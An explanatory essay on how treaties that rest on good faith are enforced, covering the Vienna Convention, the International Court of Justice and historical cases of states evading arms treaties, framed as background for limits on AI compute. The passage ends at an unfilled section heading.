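# How International Agreements That Depend on Good Faith Can Be Enforced, with an Application to AI Compute

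## What it means for a treaty to rest on good faith

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to fix borders, share rivers, open markets and limit weapons, but no government has authority over the states that sign them. When a company breaks a contract, the other side can sue it without its consent, and officials can seize its property if it ignores the judgment. A state that breaks a treaty faces a court only if it has accepted that court's authority, and there is no bailiff to enforce the judgment. Many treaties therefore depend on good faith in the everyday sense, meaning each party's willingness to keep a promise that nobody can force it to keep.

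Whether such a treaty holds depends partly on incentives and partly on law. We discuss the law first because it determines what counts as a breach and how the other parties may respond.

### Consent and the Vienna Convention

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets out how a state consents and what follows when it does. A state can consent by signature alone if the treaty allows it. More often it signs first and ratifies later, formally confirming to the other parties that it accepts the treaty. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but much of the text restates customary law, which also applies to states outside the Convention. Customary law consists of the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as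 obligatory.

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This basic rule is known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Good faith concerns how parties carry out their obligations. For example, a state that promised to admit foreign inspectors but gave them visas valid for a single afternoon would have trouble defending itself under Article 26, even if the treaty did not mention visas. Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

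Article 18 covers the period before a treaty takes effect. A state that has signed subject to ratification does not yet have to perform the treaty, but it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". For example, if the treaty requires it to hand over a ship, it may keep the ship for now but may not sink it. This duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has given its final consent has the same duty until the treaty takes effect, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

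Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs disputes about what a treaty requires. Readers must interpret the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The parties' later practice also counts if it shows that they agree on a reading. Wording and purpose usually support the same reading, but much treaty evasion occurs when they diverge. A party that wants to do something the others did not expect will then cite the wording and the others will cite the purpose, and Article 31 does not rank one above the other.

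Article 60 sets out what the other parties may do after a "material breach". This means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The definition turns on the importance of the provision; it contains no minimum for how grave the violation itself must be. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may then terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. With more than two parties the rules are tighter:

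- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the violator alone or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if a breach by one state "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the standard example, since one state's rearmament endangers all the rest.

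These rights free the injured party from its own promise, but they neither punish the violator nor make it perform. They can also be slow to use. Under Articles 65 and 66, a party that wants to terminate or suspend must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If one objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after a further twelve months, either side can start a conciliation procedure, which ends in a non-binding report. Negotiators can write better provisions on breach into the treaty itself, which Article 60 allows.

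Article 62 lets a party leave a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the change was fundamental and unforeseen, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A party that caused the change by its own breach cannot rely on it.

*Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, decided in 1997 by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, shows how narrow these exits are. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its share, and Czechoslovakia began to build a substitute, known as Variant C, that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. It argued, among other things, that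 circumstances had changed because socialist economic integration had collapsed, the project had become less profitable, and knowledge of its environmental effects had advanced. The Court rejected this argument and said that a plea of changed circumstances should apply only in exceptional cases. It found that the political and economic conditions of 1977 had not been an essential basis of a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation, and that the record did not show that profitability would fall far enough to transform the obligations. It also found that the growth of environmental knowledge was not wholly unforeseeable, and that the treaty had clauses through which the parties could adapt to it.

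Hungary could not justify termination by Czechoslovakia's breach because it gave notice too early. The judges held that building Variant C was lawful and that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary's own earlier violations had also damaged its right to terminate. On this reasoning, a state that sees its treaty partner preparing a breach cannot terminate for breach until the breach happens, unless the partner has already repudiated the treaty. This rule is awkward for agreements in which a breach takes a long time to prepare but can be completed quickly.

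### What the International Court of Justice can and cannot do

The International Court of Justice's judgments bind the states in a case, but the Court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They may agree to submit a particular dispute, as Hungary and Slovakia did. They may have joined a treaty with a clause that sends disputes under it to the Court, such as Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Or each may have made a general declaration accepting what the Court's Statute calls compulsory jurisdiction. The Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) explains that a state with such a declaration can sue any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and undertakes to appear if one of them sues it. A claimant can combine these routes, as Nicaragua did when it relied on both a declaration and the Genocide Convention against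 Germany, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. The Court also gives advisory opinions, such as its July 2025 opinion on climate change, but these state the law without deciding a case.

Under the system of declarations, states choose whether to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Iceland became the 75th state with a declaration in force in February 2026, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* (2026), so well over half of the United Nations' 193 members remain outside the system. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists only one of the Security Council's five permanent members, the United Kingdom, as a current participant. France ended its acceptance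 in 1974 and the United States in 1985. The People's Republic of China told the United Nations in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration its predecessor had made, and Russia has none. Even states that remain in the system can narrow their consent. Canada's declaration of August 2023 excludes several classes of dispute and reserves the right to add more with immediate effect.

The American withdrawal followed a lawsuit that Nicaragua filed on 9 April 1984 over military and paramilitary activities against it. The International Court of Justice (1986) recorded that Nicaragua relied on declarations by both states accepting the court's jurisdiction. Three days before the filing, the United States had modified its declaration to exclude disputes with Central American states. The court took the case anyway and found in 1986 that the United States had violated international law. By then the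 United States had terminated its declaration altogether.

Nicaragua next turned to the Security Council. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, a state that wins a case may ask the Council to act if the loser does not comply, and the Council may decide on measures. The United States, a permanent member, vetoed a resolution calling for compliance, and Nicaragua never received compensation under the judgment. A permanent member can therefore block the last legal step for enforcing a judgment against it.

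Consent to a court's jurisdiction is harder to withdraw when a state gives it in a treaty than when it gives it in a separate declaration. In May 1986, Honduras added exceptions to its declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. About two months later, Nicaragua sued it over alleged armed activities, and Honduras argued that the exceptions kept the case out of court. The Court (1988) unanimously disagreed. Both states belonged to the Pact of Bogotá, a treaty among American states in which the parties accept the Court's jurisdiction, and a party could not narrow that commitment through a separate declaration. Negotiators who want a court to be available for disputes therefore have good reason to put the consent in the treaty, though a party can still leave the treaty if its terms allow.

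### Good faith as a legal standard and as a motive

The Court stated the limits of good faith most clearly in the same 1988 judgment. Honduras had also argued that "elementary considerations of good faith" barred Nicaragua from suing while the Contadora process, a regional peace effort, was under way. The Court replied that good faith is a basic principle governing how states create and perform legal obligations, but that "it is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". It did not have to decide whether Nicaragua had promised to wait for the talks to end, because it found that the original Contadora mediation was already over when Nicaragua filed its case.

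Good faith shapes the duties that a treaty's text creates but does not add missing ones, so drafters cannot rely on it to fill omissions. If two states agree to limit only their land-based missiles, neither owes the other a limit on submarines, even if one of them strongly hoped for it.

Good faith can be a legal standard or a motive. The legal standard is a test of conduct. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, for instance, refers to what would be "objectively evident" to a state acting in line with normal practice and in good faith, and a judge can apply that test without finding out what a foreign minister privately wanted. As a motive, good faith means that a government intends to keep its word. A cynical government may still meet the legal standard for decades because compliance suits it. A sincere government may fall short because its parliament refuses the money or its officials cannot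 control a private firm. Governments also change, and a successor takes over the obligation but may not share the intention behind it. People who say a treaty rests on good faith usually mean that it depends on the motive and that there is little else to make governments comply.

### Binding, enforceable, and likely to be kept

Whether a promise is binding, whether it is enforceable, and whether the party that made it is likely to keep it are separate questions. A promise is binding if the law creates a duty to perform it. It is enforceable if some authority independent of the parties can compel performance or penalize failure. How likely a party is to keep it depends on what that party stands to gain or lose.

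The International Court of Justice ruled that the Danube treaty was binding. Although both sides had failed to comply, the treaty would remain in force until they agreed to end it, according to the headnote to *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)*. The judges told the two governments to negotiate, but nobody could make Hungary build its dam at Nagymaros, and it never has.

The Cuban missile crisis is the opposite case. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the American attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months. The Americans refused to put the assurance in writing, and no court could have heard a complaint about it. The last of the missiles left Turkey in April 1963. The promise was easy to keep, since the Jupiters were obsolete and American submarines could take over their role, so the example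 should not be given too much weight. But breaking the promise would have risked reopening a crisis that both governments had been desperate to end, whether or not the promise was legally binding.

An agreement is *self-enforcing* when each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach. It can work without a court or goodwill, but the parties must be able to notice a breach and respond in a way that harms the violator. Legal form can still help, because a precise text makes a breach easier to recognise and Article 60 makes it lawful to stop performing in return.

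### The mechanisms, and why compute is a hard case

Several mechanisms can give a party a reason to comply when it is tempted not to. *Reciprocity* means that each party complies only if the other does, so a party that cheats loses the benefit of the other's restraint. This works only if the other side discovers the breach, so it depends on *verification*, the collection and assessment of evidence on whether a party complies. If a breach stays hidden for a year, the violator may already have gained what it wanted before anyone can respond. Penalties make the violator lose more than the benefits of the agreement, and a treaty can make them automatic so that the violator's friends cannot delay them. In a *guarantee*, an outside state or body, called the guarantor, promises to act if a party breaks the agreement. The guarantor has to consent to this role. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention,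 a state outside a treaty takes on a duty under it only if it expressly accepts that duty in writing. The guarantor, like the parties, also needs to have something to lose by breaking its promise.

*Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Training the most advanced systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so governments that fear accidents, misuse or a rival's military advantage from these systems may see a limit on compute as a way to restrain their development. Under such a limit, each government would have to worry that another was secretly running more chips than it had declared.

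## How states get round treaties they have signed

Governments worried about secret cheating on treaties long before anyone thought of limiting AI chips, often with good reason. Some states were already breaking a treaty when they signed it, while others intended to comply at first and began violating it later.

### Why a sincere signatory may cheat

The simplest reason to cheat on a treaty is to gain an advantage. A state benefits most from a limit on weapons when it ignores the limit while its rivals comply, because it gets a lead it could not expect in an open arms race.

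Fear can also lead a government to cheat. A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its rival is cheating expects to end up weaker if it alone complies, so it may start a secret programme even though it would have preferred that nobody had one.

A treaty can also go out of date. Its terms reflect the balance of power and the governments in place when it was signed, and they may look like a bad deal if one side grows much stronger or a new government takes over. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

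Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, used commitment problems to explain why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. He described three situations. A state may attack because striking first brings an advantage. A declining state may attack before a rising one overtakes it. A state may also refuse to give up territory that would strengthen its opponent in the next dispute. Powell (2006) argued that all three share the same mechanism, in which power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount, and the state that will gain from the shift cannot commit to not exploiting it.

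Suppose states A and B share a revenue of 100 a year. If they fought now, A could expect an average of 60 a year after the costs of war. But B is building an army, and from next year A could expect only 10 a year from fighting, so B will have no reason to offer it more than that. Over five years, peace would give A at most 140, with all 100 in the first year and 10 in each of the next four, while fighting now would give it 300. B would gladly promise A 65 a year to avoid the war, and both would be better off if it kept that promise, since war wastes part of the revenue. But A knows that B could stop paying as soon as its army was ready. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states know such a guarantee would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

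A state that has signed a treaty may cheat in secret instead of going to war. A state that expects to fall behind may arm quietly as insurance, and a rising state may stop respecting terms it accepted when it was weak. Arms treaties are harder to enforce because the forbidden weapons make the violator stronger. By the time the other parties discover a secret weapons programme, the violator may be too strong to punish.

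### Hidden breach: the Soviet biological weapons programme

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and Article II gave each party nine months to destroy its stocks or turn them to peaceful purposes. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) calls the convention a true disarmament treaty because it aims to eliminate the weapons themselves, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use. Both articles relied on trust, since no inspector had the right to check compliance. A party that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

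The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger programme around genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. When Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, their government was already doing what they promised it would not do. The treaty was not legally binding until it entered into force in 1975, but the programme went on growing long after that.

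The Soviet Union was hardly sincere when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, though fear of American cheating contributed to its violations. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. Soviet officials who visited a former American weapons site in August 1972 complained that the tour was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that, according to KGB briefings, the American programme was still running. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas had concluded that Soviet officials expanded anthrax production at least partly because of this false belief.

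But some of the people spreading the story of a continuing American programme probably knew it was false. Zilinskas argues that senior intelligence officers would have seen evidence that the Americans had stopped, and that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, probably used the supposed threat to win over sceptical colleagues. Leading biologists also wanted money for genetic research and could get it from the military. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had "to string along with the capitalists for a while" as they continued their military programmes. The decision papers are still classified, and Zilinskas relied heavily on scientists who lacked the clearance to know what the leadership was thinking, so nobody can say how much of the fear was real.

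*Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants in the Soviet biological weapons programme. They worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir *Biohazard*. Zilinskas explains that the programme was kept more secret than nuclear weapons because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were illegal.

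In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, a strong hint to Western governments that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. CIA analysts suspected an accident at a weapons facility and asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of such a ban, to review the evidence. He was sceptical of their explanation, partly because most of the intelligence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, according to the National Security Archive. In the early 1990s Meselson led a team to the city and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from a military site.

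Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, confirmed the wider programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. Kremlin records published by the National Security Archive show that Soviet officials chose to keep concealing the work even then. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, raised the programme with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in June 1990, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the offensive work to stop. Zilinskas notes that officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to denying it, and that Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

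The *detection lag*, the time from the start of a breach until others can act on knowledge of it, was therefore at least fourteen years, counting from 1975. The consequences were mild. The Soviet state had collapsed before the admission, and Western governments were more concerned with unemployed weapons scientists than with punishing the breach. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the visits lapsed within a few years. The United States also paid for cooperative projects to keep former Soviet experts and materials out of other states' weapons programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes.

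The Convention still has no verification system. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to try again on a broader set of measures. It operates by consensus, so a single delegation can block the result. Iran and Russia have raised objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and the American delegation has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

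By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report formally or informally, including almost all the passages on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the verification passages deal with what future discussions might cover, so adopting them would not start any inspections, and agreement on individual passages lapses if the whole report fails. The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process could implode.

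### Gaps and cover: the Versailles and Washington treaties

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Under the treaty, an Allied commission inspected barracks and factories until January 1927, but it relied on German officials for access and had no rights outside Germany. After the commission left, the arms clauses depended on German good faith, because the League of Nations could still order investigations but never ordered one in Germany.

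German officers and firms had been working around these clauses from the start. Versailles abolished the General Staff, the army's planning body, so officers carried on much of its work in a new "Troop Office". Article 191 forbade anyone to build or acquire submarines "in Germany". In 1922 German shipbuilders, with the navy's support, opened an office in the Netherlands, where they designed submarines for foreign customers and kept their engineers in practice. One of these submarines, built in Finland, was the prototype for the first submarines Germany commissioned in 1935.

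The most sensitive work took place in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the Treaty of Versailles and wanted German technology and training. The German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925 to 1933 and later a tank school near Kazan. At Tomka, a test ground on the Volga, German and Soviet units practised with conventional and chemical weapons, according to Zilinskas. Germany could at least argue that the treaty's wording allowed the Dutch design office, but it had no such argument for Lipetsk, where it was training pilots for an air force it had promised not to have. Putting the school abroad kept it out of the inspectors' reach.

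The secret came out in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the military cooperation with Moscow and Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced it in the German parliament. The government lost a confidence vote the next day. The Allied inspectors still left the following month. Britain and France had delayed their withdrawal from the Cologne area in 1925 because of disarmament violations, but by late 1926 they cared more about reconciliation with Germany than about strict compliance.

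In March 1935 Adolf Hitler openly announced that Germany had an air force and reintroduced conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested, but in June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines and a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's. Most of Germany's rearmament came after 1933. The earlier secret programmes mainly preserved skills and tested designs, which made the later expansion faster. The flying school at Lipetsk trained little more than a hundred fighter pilots.

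Germany's case also fits the commitment problem closely. The terms of 1919 reflected its total defeat. As Germany recovered, it had less reason to accept them, and the victors found them harder to enforce.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a gap that its parties could legally use. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. For cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships, they capped only the tonnage and guns of each ship, at 10,000 tons and 8 inches. Britain wanted the limit high enough for its newest cruisers. Because the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the navies began to compete in those instead, and most of the new ships were as large as the rules allowed.

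The London Naval Treaty of 1930 partly closed the gap by capping the cruiser tonnage of Britain, Japan and the United States and putting ships with guns larger than 6.1 inches in a separate, tighter category. Japan then built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in turrets that could be replaced with 8-inch ones, and replaced them after the treaties had expired. Japan and Italy also cheated outright by building several cruisers that weighed well over the 10,000-ton limit. Governments reported the tonnage of their own ships, and no foreign inspector checked it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

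### Civilian cover, then exit: North Korea

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two other clauses rely heavily on trust. Article IV recognises every party's right to civilian nuclear technology, much of which is also useful for making bombs. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a bomb while it is a member, then withdraw and keep it.

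North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when it was seeking power reactors from the Soviet Union. The treaty required it to conclude an inspection agreement within eighteen months, but it did not bring one into force until 1992. By then it had started up a reactor at Yongbyon, which it described as a power project, and was building a plant nearby to separate the spent fuel's plutonium, which can be used in either a reactor or a bomb.

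North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. The inspectors arrived in 1992, and chemical analysis of samples from the site soon indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times over three years, so it might have had more than it admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended that decision in June, one day before the withdrawal was to take effect.

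The United States and North Korea then signed a deal in 1994, known as the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to weapons. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

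On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many governments disputed this, but nobody could make North Korea stay. The Security Council discussed the matter that April but took no action, partly because China opposed it. The Council imposed no sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme until after the country tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

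Historians still disagree about North Korea's intentions. It may have wanted a bomb from the beginning, or it may have treated the programme as something to trade until the 2002 dispute convinced it that no trade would last. Either way, it had the same opportunities under the treaty.

### Open suspension: Russia and New START

New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). It had detailed rules for on-site inspections, so it relied much less on trust than the Biological Weapons Convention. But the inspections depended on each government being willing to keep admitting the other's officials.

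Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them, and in January 2023 the US State Department declared it in violation. On 21 February, Putin announced in a televised speech that Russia was suspending its participation, so no intelligence work was needed to detect it. He argued that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine.

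Russia suspended its participation in New START instead of withdrawing. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but did not provide for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped exchanging data about its forces, but both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States responded by withholding its own data. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely on satellites, other intelligence and the other's word.

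New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused. China has little incentive to join because its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* (Daily Sabah) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible. Nearly eight months later its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

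No binding limit has replaced New START. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration would not force any country to comply. The American and Russian militaries have at least restored a high-level channel of communication, which they agreed to do on the day the treaty expired.

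### Where inspection, drafting or a cost of leaving would have helped

Better inspection would have made the most difference in the Soviet case. The programme occupied dozens of sites for years, and outsiders learned its extent only from people who had worked in it. Inspectors would still have had a hard job, because the equipment that grows anthrax for a weapon can also grow bacteria for a vaccine, and Biopreparat could present its laboratories as civilian. Regular visits would probably have forced the Soviet Union to give up its largest production plants, though small research teams might have survived. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a treaty with such visits in 1972, since it had resisted foreign inspectors throughout the Cold War.

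More inspection would have helped less in Germany's case. Inspectors at Lipetsk could have exposed the flying school there sooner, but the Soviet Union would have had to let them in. The Allies also knew about many violations and did little about them. By 1935 Hitler was announcing his breaches in public, and no government was willing to do what was needed to stop him.

Tighter drafting in 1922, with a cap on total cruiser tonnage, would have prevented much of the cruiser race, as the negotiators of 1930 evidently recognised. But the Mogami class shows the limits of this approach, because designers will study any new rule as carefully as the last. It helps to limit what the parties actually fear, in this case the total strength of a fleet, and to meet regularly to revise the rules as technology changes.

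In North Korea's case, the treaty needed both tighter drafting and heavier penalties for leaving. Inspectors caught the false declaration in 1992, fourteen years before the first nuclear test, so the other parties had plenty of warning. But the treaty let North Korea keep everything it had built as a member. A clause requiring a departing state to shut down or hand back such facilities would have given the other parties a clear legal claim. North Korea might well have ignored it, so the clause would have needed penalties that took effect as soon as the country left, rather than after a bomb test.

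The problem with New START was almost entirely that leaving carried little penalty. Russia was already under heavy Western sanctions in 2023, and the United States had little left to withhold except its own cooperation under the treaty. The treaty then expired in February 2026, so neither government had to leave. Its negotiators could have made it continue until a party gave notice, which would have required one government to take responsibility for ending it. In 2026, that government might well have been the United States. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that extending the treaty would not have benefited his country even if it had been legally possible, according to Fox News.

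## Whether treaties change behaviour without enforcement

The breaches described above were serious but unusual. Most states keep most of their treaties, even though other governments rarely punish breaches. Scholars disagree about whether this is because governments are willing to keep ambitious promises without threats or because they mostly promise things they were going to do anyway.

### Management or enforcement

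In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars, argued that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They traced most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or trained officials, and social and economic changes that governments could not control. If a poor country promises to cut its emissions but has no means of measuring them, fining it will not help much. The Chayeses wanted the parties to treat such a breach as a shared problem and solve it through consultation, technical help and more open reporting. Political scientists call this view the *managerial school*.

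Members of the managerial school also doubted that punishment works. The Chayeses thought the legitimacy of economic sanctions suspect, because sanctions succeed mainly against weak states and only major powers can impose them alone. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studied oil pollution at sea, added that a state that retaliates by also breaking the treaty may hurt the parties that kept it and barely affect the violator. The Chayeses thought that a high probability of discovery would deter deliberate cheats even without sanctions, because it would reduce what they could expect to gain.

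*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high but disputes what the managerial school infers from it. Its example is a school board member who wants to show that cuts to music education do no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn, so she can't judge the effect of rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

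Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to violate, so the treaties that exist are not a random sample of the treaties that states could have made. Statisticians call this a *selection problem*. Compliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have emitted 100 tonnes of a pollutant anyway and a treaty allows it 98, perfect compliance is almost no evidence of whether it would have accepted a limit of 50.

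Downs and colleagues argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because a state usually gains more by cheating on them while others comply. They illustrated this with a model of tariff cuts and then looked for deep treaties that had survived without enforcement. They found few in arms control before the late 1980s. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, the follow-up signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

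Downs and colleagues found the treaties at the end of the Cold War harder to explain, and admitted that they had no easy answer. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut the two sides' nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither relied on formal penalties. Downs and colleagues suggested that these treaties were shallower than they looked, because the Soviet political system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing. That is plausible for START but less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, although Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to change its foreign policy.

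The managerial school's account of why breaches happen fits many environmental treaties but few of the cases in the previous section. Ambiguous wording did not cause the Soviet Union to build a secret biological weapons programme, and Japan was able to weigh its own cruisers. Trade violations often had a political motive too. The United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus imports because domestic producers wanted protection.

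Both schools cite the rules against oil pollution by tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit how much oil ships discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would not need to pump oily water overboard. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet owners complied almost perfectly. Managerialists regard this as a model case, since an inspector can check for a tank far more easily than for a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues pointed out that port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Officials needed a way to tell which ships to detain, and owners had more reason to fear an inspection because it could lead to detention.

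### The correlation between depth and enforcement

Downs (1998) reported a more systematic test in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, for which he and two colleagues examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, and five were worded too vaguely to classify. The other ten referred to specific sanctions, fines, a sanctioning procedure or enforcement under domestic law. Downs and his colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

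This supports the claim that deep treaties and strong enforcement go together, at least in environmental policy, but it is weaker evidence that enforcement makes deep treaties work. Downs called the measure of depth "admittedly crude". It assumed that without the agreement, states would have continued as they were at signing, and it counted later changes in behaviour as depth. If a cheaper technology reduced pollution after signing, that reduction was counted too. An ambitious treaty that everyone ignored would have scored as shallow, because the measure was based on what states did, not what they had promised. The correlation could therefore arise because enforcement changes behaviour, because governments attach it to treaties they already take seriously, or both.

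Downs acknowledged that the cleanest test would compare deep treaties that differed only in whether they had enforcement. Governments make too few deep treaties without it. Some deep treaties do have weak enforcement, and they seem to count against the managerial school. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued ambitious but weakly enforced agreements, and states often broke them. Under the old world trade rules, the losing party could veto a ruling against it. Governments removed that veto when they agreed to much deeper trade liberalisation in the 1990s.

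Counting punishments does not show whether the threat of punishment changes behaviour, because a threat that deters every violation is never carried out. The record then looks the same as if the threat had been irrelevant.

### What a review of 224 studies found

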